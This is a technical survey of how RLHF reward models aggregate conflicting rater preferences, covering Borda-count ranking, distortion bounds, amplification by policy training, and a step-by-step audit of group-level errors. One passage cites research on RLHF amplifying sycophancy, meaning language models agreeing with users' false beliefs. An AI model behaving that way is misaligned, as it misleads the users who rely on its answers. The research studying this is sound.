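The averaging argument treats one pair at a time, but a reward model has to score many responses, and a single score per response usually can't reproduce the pooled share on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average rate of winning against the others.

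The proof rests on what happens at the lowest point of the loss. If one adds up the slopes for all the pairs that include response $a$ and sets the sum to zero, the result is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the pooled share that prefers $a$ to $c$. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for $a$ when it meets every other response once, and the right side is its actual number of wins. The fitted model must get this total right for every response, even where it gets the separate pairs wrong. Because predicted wins rise with the score, the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

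Training on pooled choices can put a majority's favourite in second place. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

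| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The model scores B above A, although the larger group prefers A. This isn't obviously bad, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 40% of raters put A last. But the result depends on C, a response that nobody ranks first. If the developer leaves C out, raters compare only A and B, and A wins.

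The theorem depends on the developer picking pairs uniformly at random, collecting unlimited data and allowing each response any score. If raters in this example see the pair A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A scores higher. Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model with limited features can depart from Borda count entirely and even contradict a unanimous preference. In practice, raters compare only a few of the possible responses to a prompt, and the model infers the rest from other prompts. Borda count is therefore best regarded as the tendency of pooled training rather than an exact description of any deployed model.

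Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the prediction in a small artificial setting where each option was a number between 0 and 1. Every rater valued options below 0.8 at their own number. For options at 0.8 or above, half of the raters valued them at twice their number and the other half at zero. An option at 0.9 therefore had an average value of 0.9, among the highest available, but its Borda count was only about 0.5, the same as that of an uncontroversial option at 0.4. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda counts rather than the average values.

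Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three responses, the 60% who prefer A could claim to rank C above B. B's average would drop to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. A rater who understood the system could do this, and the stored triples would look like ordinary disagreement.

### What a choice leaves out

Borda count, like majority voting, takes no account of how much is at stake for each rater. The chatbot for college admissions shows what this can cost. Suppose that leaving out the Pell Grant is worth 1 unit to each of the 80% of users from high-income families and costs each of the other 20% of users 10 units. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The average effect is

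$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2.$$

Users are worse off on average without the information, but 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the answer that omits it about 1.39 higher. If low-income users lost 100 units instead of 10, the data would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that neither more data nor a better loss function can solve this problem in general. In their example, everyone values option $a$ at 0. In one population, half of the people value option $b$ at 3 and half at −1, so $b$ is better on average. In another, half value $b$ at 1 and half at −3, so $b$ is worse on average. Exactly half of the choices go to $b$ in both populations, so no method that uses only these choices can rank the options correctly in both.

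Pooled training can even fail to favour an option that has both majority support and the highest average value. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of people value option $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For option $b$, 90% of people value it at 3 and 10% value it at 1. Everyone values option $c$ at 2. Option $a$ has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for $b$, and a majority prefers it to each alternative. But pooled training gives $b$ the higher score, because $b$ wins 65% of its comparisons on average and $a$ wins only 60%. Option $b$ has the higher average because 90% of people prefer it to $c$.

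The loss ranks options by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option, as random slips of judgement might. Group disagreement breaks this condition because, on an opposed pair, the same fact about a person that raises their value for A also lowers their value for B.

Giving stronger preferences more weight is not always desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A method that counted a loss of 100 as ten times a loss of 10 would also give more influence to anyone who exaggerated.

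Real raters are somewhat inconsistent, and the degree of inconsistency gives a little information about how strongly they prefer an answer. If each user in the Pell Grant example chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, a high-income user who gains 1 unit picks the answer without the grant 73% of the time. The pooled share for that answer is then about 58%. But the logistic curve is nearly flat for large gains and losses, so if low-income users lost 3 units instead of 10, the pooled share would only rise to about 59%. The average effect would change from −1.2 to +0.2, which would reverse the right decision.

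### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that the user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\gamma$ determines how reliably users choose the response that is better for them. (The paper calls this parameter $\beta$, but it is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

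If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

even with unlimited users. Borda count, and so RLHF without a KL constraint, has a distortion of at most the square of this number.

| $\gamma$ | Chance of choosing one's best response over one's worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda count |
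|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices are what reveal a weak preference. If a person always picks the better response, their choices don't show whether it was slightly or vastly better.

The proof of the lower bound uses a small group with intense preferences. The minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and everything else at a small amount, such as 0.1. With $\gamma = 5$, a minority of about 20% exactly balances the majority, and every comparison between two responses splits 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 of the others, but the data can't show which response it is. When there are many responses, any method will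 almost certainly choose one of the others.

With the KL constraint, standard RLHF can do far worse than the table suggests, because its distortion can grow exponentially with $\gamma$. In the example behind this result, training favours a tiny group over nearly everyone else. Suppose $\gamma = 10$ and there are three responses, A, B and C. Two users in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Raters mostly compare A with C and B with C. Because of the two users, B beats C slightly more often than A does, about 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2. If direct comparisons between A and B are rare enough, the reward model scores B above A. If the starting language model also almost never produces C, and the constraint keeps it that way, training pushes the model towards B, whose average utility is 0.0002, and away from A, whose average utility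 is 0.1.

Distortion grows exponentially only if raters spend their time on a response that the language model rarely produces and the reward model is least accurate on the responses that the language model does produce. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to this mismatch between the responses that raters compared and the responses that the starting model generates. Without the mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards grows only in proportion to $\gamma$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the newer one is better read as a refinement than a rebuttal. A developer whose raters compare fresh outputs from the model in training should be close to the case without the mismatch, but one who reuses an old dataset of other models' responses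 may not be.

Gölz and colleagues also studied Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a language model that no other permitted model would beat in more than half of comparisons on average. This method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. But distortion depends on average utility across users, so it can be low even when a model serves one group badly. Suppose two groups of equal size each get a utility of 1 from their own preferred response and 0 from the other's. A model that always gives the first group's response has an average utility of 0.5. No fixed policy has a higher average, so the distortion is 1, the lowest possible value, even though the second group's utility is 0.

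Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion separately for each group. They used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person for training. With Nash learning, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.28, meaning that the group's best single option would have given its members 28% more utility. A method that used each person's group memberships and could assign different coffees to different people reduced the figure to 1.08. Each person still supplied only one comparison, so part of the loss came from giving everyone the same choice rather than from a shortage of data. Choosing among four coffees is very different from choosing among chatbot responses, so the result is little guide to how large the loss would be there.

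### How policy training enlarges a small lead

So far the smaller group has lost the ranking, but what its members actually see depends on the language model. If a reward model fits the pooled share $p$ on a pair, its margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a starting model that produces A and B equally often, the formula for the best language model under the KL penalty becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

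where $\beta$ is once more the weight of the penalty. For the opposed pairs in the 80/20 example, where $p = 0.74$, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Odds of A to B after training | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 8.1 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | about 35,000 to 1 | 0.003% |

At $\beta = 1$, the responses split as the raters did, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the response that 90% of the minority group prefers has almost disappeared. The reward model is the same in every row, and the change comes from the strength of the training that follows, so a developer can't detect it by testing the reward model.

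Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for such changes. Their subject is the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics holds for any trait of a response, including the trait of being the kind that a minority group prefers. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the trait and 0 if not. Then the change in how often the trait appears is

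$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(g(y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]},$$

with both quantities computed over the starting model's responses. The trait becomes rarer exactly when responses that have it tend to carry less exponential weight. For B at $\beta = 1$ the formula gives −0.24, the drop from 50% to 26%.

The exponential makes the highest scores count most, so a trait with a low average score can become more common under strong training if a few responses that have it score extremely well. Whether a minority group's preferred style becomes more or less common may therefore depend on its best examples rather than its typical ones. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If B made up only 1% of that model's responses, training could reduce its share by at most one percentage point, and most of the group's loss would have happened before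 any rater made a choice.

Developers who skip this training and instead return the highest-scoring of several responses get a similar effect. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and A scores higher. B is then returned only when every candidate is a B, which with ten candidates happens once in 1,024 prompts. Because this method uses only the order of the scores, B is returned just as rarely when 51% of raters prefer A as when 99% do.

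Trained language models show a much milder effect than these formulas allow, at least in the one set of simulations that measured it by group. Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B on each of their pooled reward models and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, according to each group's preferences. On three datasets with a 10:1 ratio, the trained models won 54% to 56% of comparisons by the majority group's standard and 45% to 46% by the minority group's, so by the minority's standard training made the model slightly worse. The effect may be milder because real responses differ in many ways besides the one that divides the groups, and because PPO only approximates the optimum. With 50 prompts, a result four or five points below 50% on one dataset could be chance, but it appeared on all three.

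## Telling opposed preferences from noise

Two groups form an opposed pair when their majorities prefer different responses. Researchers have to infer those majorities from a few choices by each group, and a sample that small can easily favor the response the group's majority doesn't prefer.

Suppose there are no groups at all, and everyone independently chooses A over B 74% of the time. Three raters happen to represent some country or age bracket. The chance that at least two of them choose B is

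$$3 \times 0.26^2 \times 0.74 + 0.26^3 \approx 0.17.$$

The group will therefore appear to prefer B on about 17% of such pairs, even though its members are no different from other raters. This falls to 11% with five raters and 4% with eleven.

Noise accounts for a larger share of apparent opposition when real opposition is rare. In the 80/20 example, each rater follows their own group's view 90% of the time. If the groups have opposed views on only 3% of pairs, at least two of three minority raters will vote against the larger group's view on 97% of those pairs, but also on 2.8% of the pairs where the groups agree. Because agreed pairs are so much more common, real reversals make up 2.9% of all pairs and false ones 2.7%, so nearly half of the apparent opposition would be due to chance.

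A count of disagreements is therefore evidence of opposed preferences only if it exceeds what chance would produce.

### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, either declaring a tie or calling one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, so a rater's preference is the difference between their scores for the two responses. Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

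Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten sources. One pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

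| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
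| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Many of the examples are mundane. Someone asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and raters disagreed on whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Someone else asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" and got two nonsense poems.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than from raters' mistakes. The table supports this, since most of the sources it lists are things sensible people differ about. But a sensible reason for a choice doesn't show that the rater would choose the same way again, or that similar people would agree. For example, someone might choose the long answer about necklaces one day and the short one the next.

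The 39% doesn't settle this either. Ignoring ties, four raters from a single population would disagree on 40% of pairs if each picked the more popular response 88% of the time.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

A reward model should give a smaller margin to pairs people disagree on than to pairs they agree on, whatever causes the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs.

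The models scored response pairs that raters disagreed about much as they scored pairs that raters agreed on. One model was trained to predict the majority's helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response, and by 1.34 when each response had a rater who significantly preferred it. The average difference was only 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

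The Bradley–Terry models did no better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins could identify pairs with strong disagreement. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and models trained on every rater's label scored 0.44 and 0.49.

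Training on every label lets dissenting choices reduce the margin between two responses' scores for pairs in the training data. But for a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone how much raters will disagree, and a single score per response probably reflects which qualities raters usually prefer rather than how many raters dislike them. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response identified disputed pairs better.

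Language models used as judges have the same weakness, which matters because they now supply most preference labels. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner on 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. The gap was wider on HelpSteer2, at 57% and 65%. When raters split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

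### Experts and crowd workers

Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair in MultiPref, so the two kinds of rater can also be compared. Jha (2026) asked in *Whose Gold?* how much the labels depend on which kind the developer hires.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, counting a tie as a separate verdict, so any "expert majority" would depend on an arbitrary rule for half of the data. Depending on the rule, the rate at which experts and crowd workers pick opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons (28%) in which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed among themselves. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd workers' in 23.6% of these, and the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2%. The rate of opposite winners was similar, at 8.5%, in MT-Bench, a smaller dataset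 with verdicts from its creators and from recruited experts.

Despite this, both sets of labels gave the same ranking of the six language models in MultiPref by win rate. Jha warns against relying much on that agreement, because at least one model changed places in 28% of the trials when he resampled the comparisons. He estimates that the figure would be 86% for a leaderboard of ten models. A reward model also learns from individual pairs, where opposite verdicts don't cancel out as they do in an average. For this reason, Jha expects the choice of raters to affect reward models, but he did not train any.

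Jha does not compare the 9.2% with a chance rate. A rough one can be calculated by assuming that experts and crowd workers belong to a single population and that, on every pair, 66% of people prefer the more popular response, 17% prefer the other and 17% call it a tie.

| | MultiPref | One population, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 50% | 51% |
| Experts agree with each other and crowd workers do too | 28% | 24% |
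| The experts' verdict then differs from the crowd workers' | 24% | 21% |
| They name opposite winners | 9% | 10% |

A population with no expert or crowd preferences would produce figures close to all of these. This doesn't prove that the two kinds of rater are alike, because real pairs vary in how one-sided they are, and the chance rate could be well below or well above 10% depending on the mixture. But the 9.2% by itself is not evidence of opposed preferences.

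The same data could provide a better baseline, using the comparisons in which two of the four raters chose A and two chose B. Four people can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and only one of them puts the two experts together. If expertise made no difference, the experts would therefore agree in about a third of these comparisons, however strongly raters in general favored one response. A clearly higher share would show that experts and crowd workers tend to have different preferences.

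Jha does report one sign that the two groups differ. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd workers' verdicts 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that gap in all three. But the experts might only have been less consistent or used the tie option differently, and neither would mean that their preferences were the opposite of the crowd's.

### When a rater would accept either response

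Some opposed preferences may arise because raters are required to choose between two answers. For example, a chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater may find both answers acceptable and still have to pick one.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They recruited 20 Malaysians of various ethnic backgrounds and showed them prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three AI responses to each. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a reason. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts in the final data. On 79% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three people, so a procedure that kept only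 the winner would have discarded a response with majority support.

Chua and colleagues interpret these extra responses as reflecting different but valid cultural and historical perspectives. The 79% doesn't establish this, because random acceptance would produce about the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each person had accepted each response with a probability of 65%, regardless of its content, at least two out of three people would have accepted a given response 72% of the time, and more than one response would have had majority support on about 80% of the prompts.

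The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they did not choose at random. For example, on a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, people accepted one response for its pragmatic advice and another for weighing moral principle against career obligations.

Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. When someone would be content with either answer, a forced choice is weak evidence of their values, and they could easily choose differently on another day. A small group of such raters will often appear to oppose the majority by chance. On 41% of the prompts, two or more responses tied for the most support, so the overall winner would have depended on how the developer broke ties.

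### How well demographic labels predict preferences

Majorities in different groups do disagree on political questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split almost evenly, 49% to 48%, over whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) or treat everyone equally. The survey found that 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Gaps that large in a national survey are hard to attribute to noise.

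It is less clear that demographic groups want opposite things from an AI system. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants.

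These are differences in the level of the ratings. If every man rated each response one point less toxic than every woman did, men and women would still rank any two responses in the same order. The result shows that the groups use the scales differently, or see different amounts of toxicity in the same text, but it doesn't show that they rank any pair of responses in opposite orders.

People in the same group also disagreed a good deal with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained to please conservatives as a group would therefore be learning from toxicity ratings on which conservatives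 often disagree.

Even so, the dissenting ratings seem to have contained useful information. Ali and colleagues found that training language models on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on the majority's verdict. If dissent were only noise, removing it by majority vote should have helped. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because about three people rated each response, so voting left only about a third as many training records.

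An older experiment tested more directly whether a model trained on a group's labels is the best predictor of that group's labels. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of social-media comments that were similar except for the group they mentioned, and asked whether a moderator should treat the two alike. They then trained separate classifiers on each demographic group's labels, using BERT, a language model from 2018.

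On Republicans' held-out labels, the classifier that Lerner and colleagues trained on Republicans' labels scored 58.9%, and the one they trained on Democrats' labels scored 58.8%. (These are balanced accuracies, which give the two possible answers equal weight.) On labels from people who were not white, the classifier trained on white people's labels scored 58.4%, and the one trained on the group's own labels scored 55.6%. If two groups had opposite views on many pairs, each group's classifier should have done well on its own group and badly on the other. Instead, some groups' labels were easier to predict whichever classifier the researchers used.

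The study's design made this result likely, so the evidence that demographic labels matter little is weaker than it looks. Too few people had given their own opinion to train on, so the classifiers were trained on people's guesses about what the average American would think. Republicans and Democrats guessing at the same public opinion had good reason to give similar answers.

### Labels that may not be preferences at all

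Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before asking whose preferences a reward model should follow, one should check that the labels express preferences at all. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many gave answers that were close to random. He called these non-attitudes, meaning answers people gave because they were asked, though they had no opinion.

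In other cases people form an opinion on the spot, using whatever considerations come to mind, so their answers change with the wording or the day. People may also understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they could choose opposite responses even if they share the same values.

To see how common such problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for people who had scored the same, or nearly the same, response to the same prompt twice. In about 20% of these cases, the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale from 1 to 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

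Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical and classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as opinions formed on the spot and 9% as signs of confusion about the task. These are shares of the inconsistent cases, which were a minority, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. Scoring one response also differs from choosing between two, since someone who uses the scale erratically might still choose the same response every time.

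Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by less than 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

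Inconsistent raters also tended to be lenient. On average, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Unreliable labels can decide which side wins, but they may not account for the whole 18.6%, because removing people at random would also overturn some narrow majorities. The link with leniency may also be partly mechanical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If lenient raters do hold a more permissive view but express it inconsistently, filtering them out removes a minority opinion along with the noise.

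Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so such a filter is less likely to exclude one demographic group in particular. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model.

### What repeated questions could settle

The direct way to find out whether a choice is stable is to ask the same person again. Let $c$ be a person's chance of choosing A on a particular pair, and let $p$ be the average of $c$ over everyone. Two people drawn at random make the same choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, the probability that the same person chooses the same response twice is

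$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2\operatorname{Var}(c),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(c)$ measures how much people differ in their chance of choosing A. When people agree with themselves no more often than they agree with strangers, there are no lasting differences between them, and all the disagreement is noise.

The table applies this to three populations in which 74% of choices go to A.

| Population | Same person asked twice | Two people in the same group | Two people in different groups |
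|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 74% of the time | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Fixed personal tastes, unrelated to group | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Opposed groups, as in the 80/20 example | 82% | 82% | 18% |

Asking each rater a question only once cannot separate random choices from fixed personal tastes, because the two differ only in how often people give the same answer when asked again. Repeating questions is especially useful when nobody has recorded the raters' groups, since it can show that lasting differences exist before anyone knows what they are about. But it doesn't replace a larger sample. If three raters from a small country each choose B twice, we can be fairly confident that those three prefer B, but not that their compatriots do.

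Few data exist on whether people make the same choice between AI responses when asked twice, but those that do suggest a lot of noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, the figure was 59% (17 of 29), not far above the 50% expected by chance. For the other comparisons, it was 74%.

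A person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will repeat a choice 68% of the time, and two people with identical tastes and that same reliability will agree on 68% of pairs. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The tasks were different and ten people is a very small sample, but agreement at that level can occur without any lasting difference in taste.

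People can be much more consistent when the question is descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order of the responses reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Different people's ratings of similarity in meaning, however, correlated at only about 0.45. Before calling a disagreement real, one would hope to find this combination of consistent individuals and differences between them. But agreement within one point is a lenient standard, because on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", one point can be the difference between a preference and a tie.

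Few datasets allow this kind of check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat about 5% of items, which would add little cost and give at least a partial measure of stability.

Repetition cannot detect every problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be consistent, and so will one who always picks the longer response without reading either. If most people in one country took "helpful" to mean informative and most people in another took it to mean something else, their choices could form stable opposed pairs even though both groups wanted the same things. Researchers would have to ask raters how they interpreted the question to find this out.

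Working conditions might also produce a false group difference. Raters who spend hours on distressing material could become harsher or more eager for comforting replies. Those working under the same conditions might change in the same direction, so pooling their choices would not cancel the effect. If one contractor's staff in one country handled most of the distressing material, the effect would look like a national preference. This hypothesis has no direct evidence yet, but a developer could test it by giving raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift.

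## Finding the errors when raters' groups are recorded

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can look for opposed-group errors directly. The developer needs response pairs that were not used to train the reward model, several judgements of each pair from every group, and the model's scores for both responses.

### The audit, step by step

1. Choose the groups and the list of subjects before looking at any results. An auditor who tries many divisions and keeps the most striking one will find opposition in pure noise.
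2. Split the raters at random into two halves. Use the choices of one half to decide which pairs are opposed and which are agreed.
3. Use the choices of the other half to measure group accuracy, separately for agreed and opposed pairs.
4. For each pair, record the reward margin in favour of the response that the smaller group's majority prefers. A negative margin means the model ranks that response second.
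5. Sort the opposed pairs by subject and repeat steps 3 and 4 within each subject.

In the 80/20 example, with 30% of pairs opposed, a perfect audit would give these results:

| | Agreed pairs | Opposed pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Minority group's accuracy | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Average margin towards the minority group's preference | +2.20 | −1.05 | +1.22 |

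Without step 2, the developer would see only the last column, where the average margin is positive and the model seems to match the minority group's preferences. The split also separates avoidable errors, which occur on agreed pairs, from the forced errors on opposed pairs.

Later training amplifies margins, so a margin of −0.05 harms the minority group far less than one of −1.05. Some reward models spread their scores more widely than others, so an auditor comparing several models should first divide each model's margins by their standard deviation.

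### Why one set of choices can't do both jobs

If everyone in a population chooses A 74% of the time, at least two of three raters from a small group will still choose B on about 17% of pairs by chance, and the group will appear to prefer B on those pairs. If the auditor labels those pairs opposed and scores the model on the same choices, a model that ranks A first will match at most one of the three choices on each pair, and 30% of them on average. This looks like a serious reversal of the group's preferences, even though three new members of the group would choose A 74% of the time.

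No rater can have answers in both halves. A rater with an unusual but fixed taste will keep making the same choice, so more answers from that person would confirm the taste without showing that the group shares it.

Splitting the raters leaves a smaller error that makes the model look better than it is. In the 80/20 example, with three minority raters in the half used to find opposed pairs, the groups actually agree on about 6% of the pairs identified as opposed, and the model's accuracy for the minority group is measured as 15% when it is really 10%. If only 3% of all pairs are opposed, nearly half of those identified are false, and the measured accuracy is 49%, which an auditor could easily mistake for a model that is guessing. Using five minority raters per pair would lower it to 27%. An auditor who expects opposition to be rare therefore needs more raters per pair, not only more pairs.

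### How many labels the audit needs

Suppose the second half of the raters supplies 1,000 choices. With 20% minority raters and 30% opposed pairs, only $1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 60$ of them are minority choices on opposed pairs. If the model matches 10% of those, the 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{60}} \approx 0.076$$

in each direction, or about 8 points. That is accurate enough to rule out guessing.

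Milder reversals take far more data to detect. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation with ten majority users for every minority user, the reward model matched 42% of the minority's choices. To have an 80% chance of telling 42% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 300 choices of the relevant kind. At 60 such choices per thousand, the auditor must collect 5,000 choices for scoring and another 5,000 for finding the pairs. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human comparison, these 10,000 choices would cost at least $10,000 and could cost more than $100,000.

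Recruiting more minority raters is cheaper than recruiting more of everyone. If half of the raters belong to the minority group, the auditor needs 2,000 choices for scoring, instead of 5,000, to get the 300 choices. The auditor can then weight each group by its true size when calculating overall accuracy.

These figures assume that choices are independent, which is optimistic when each person judges many pairs. If 60 choices come from three people who made 20 each, and the correlation between one person's results on different pairs is 0.1, the effective sample is $60/(1 + 19 \times 0.1)$, or about 21. Sixty people making one choice each would provide much better evidence about the group.

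Breaking the results down by subject leaves even fewer choices to analyze in each category. In one set of chatbot conversations, discussed below, 22% were about race and 7% about medicine. If the 60 choices followed the same pattern, 13 would concern race and 4 medicine. An auditor with a budget for 1,000 choices can look for a large reversal overall, or in one or two subjects chosen beforehand, but not in ten subjects.

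### Measuring whether a group has a view of its own

Before running a full audit, a developer needs some idea of which groups to include. One approach is to compare agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else. This requires many ratings of each item, but most datasets have only three to five per item.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. In the smaller of the dataset's two parts, 123 people in the United States rated the safety of a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. The conversations had at most five turns, and the people talking to the chatbot were trying to provoke an unsafe answer. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, so any two of them can be compared on the full set.

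The raters judged safety instead of choosing between two responses, so a difference between groups may only show that one group is stricter. The crowd's majority disagreed with an expert's verdict on 34% of the conversations. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these ratings to test a measure they call the group association index:

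$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}.$$

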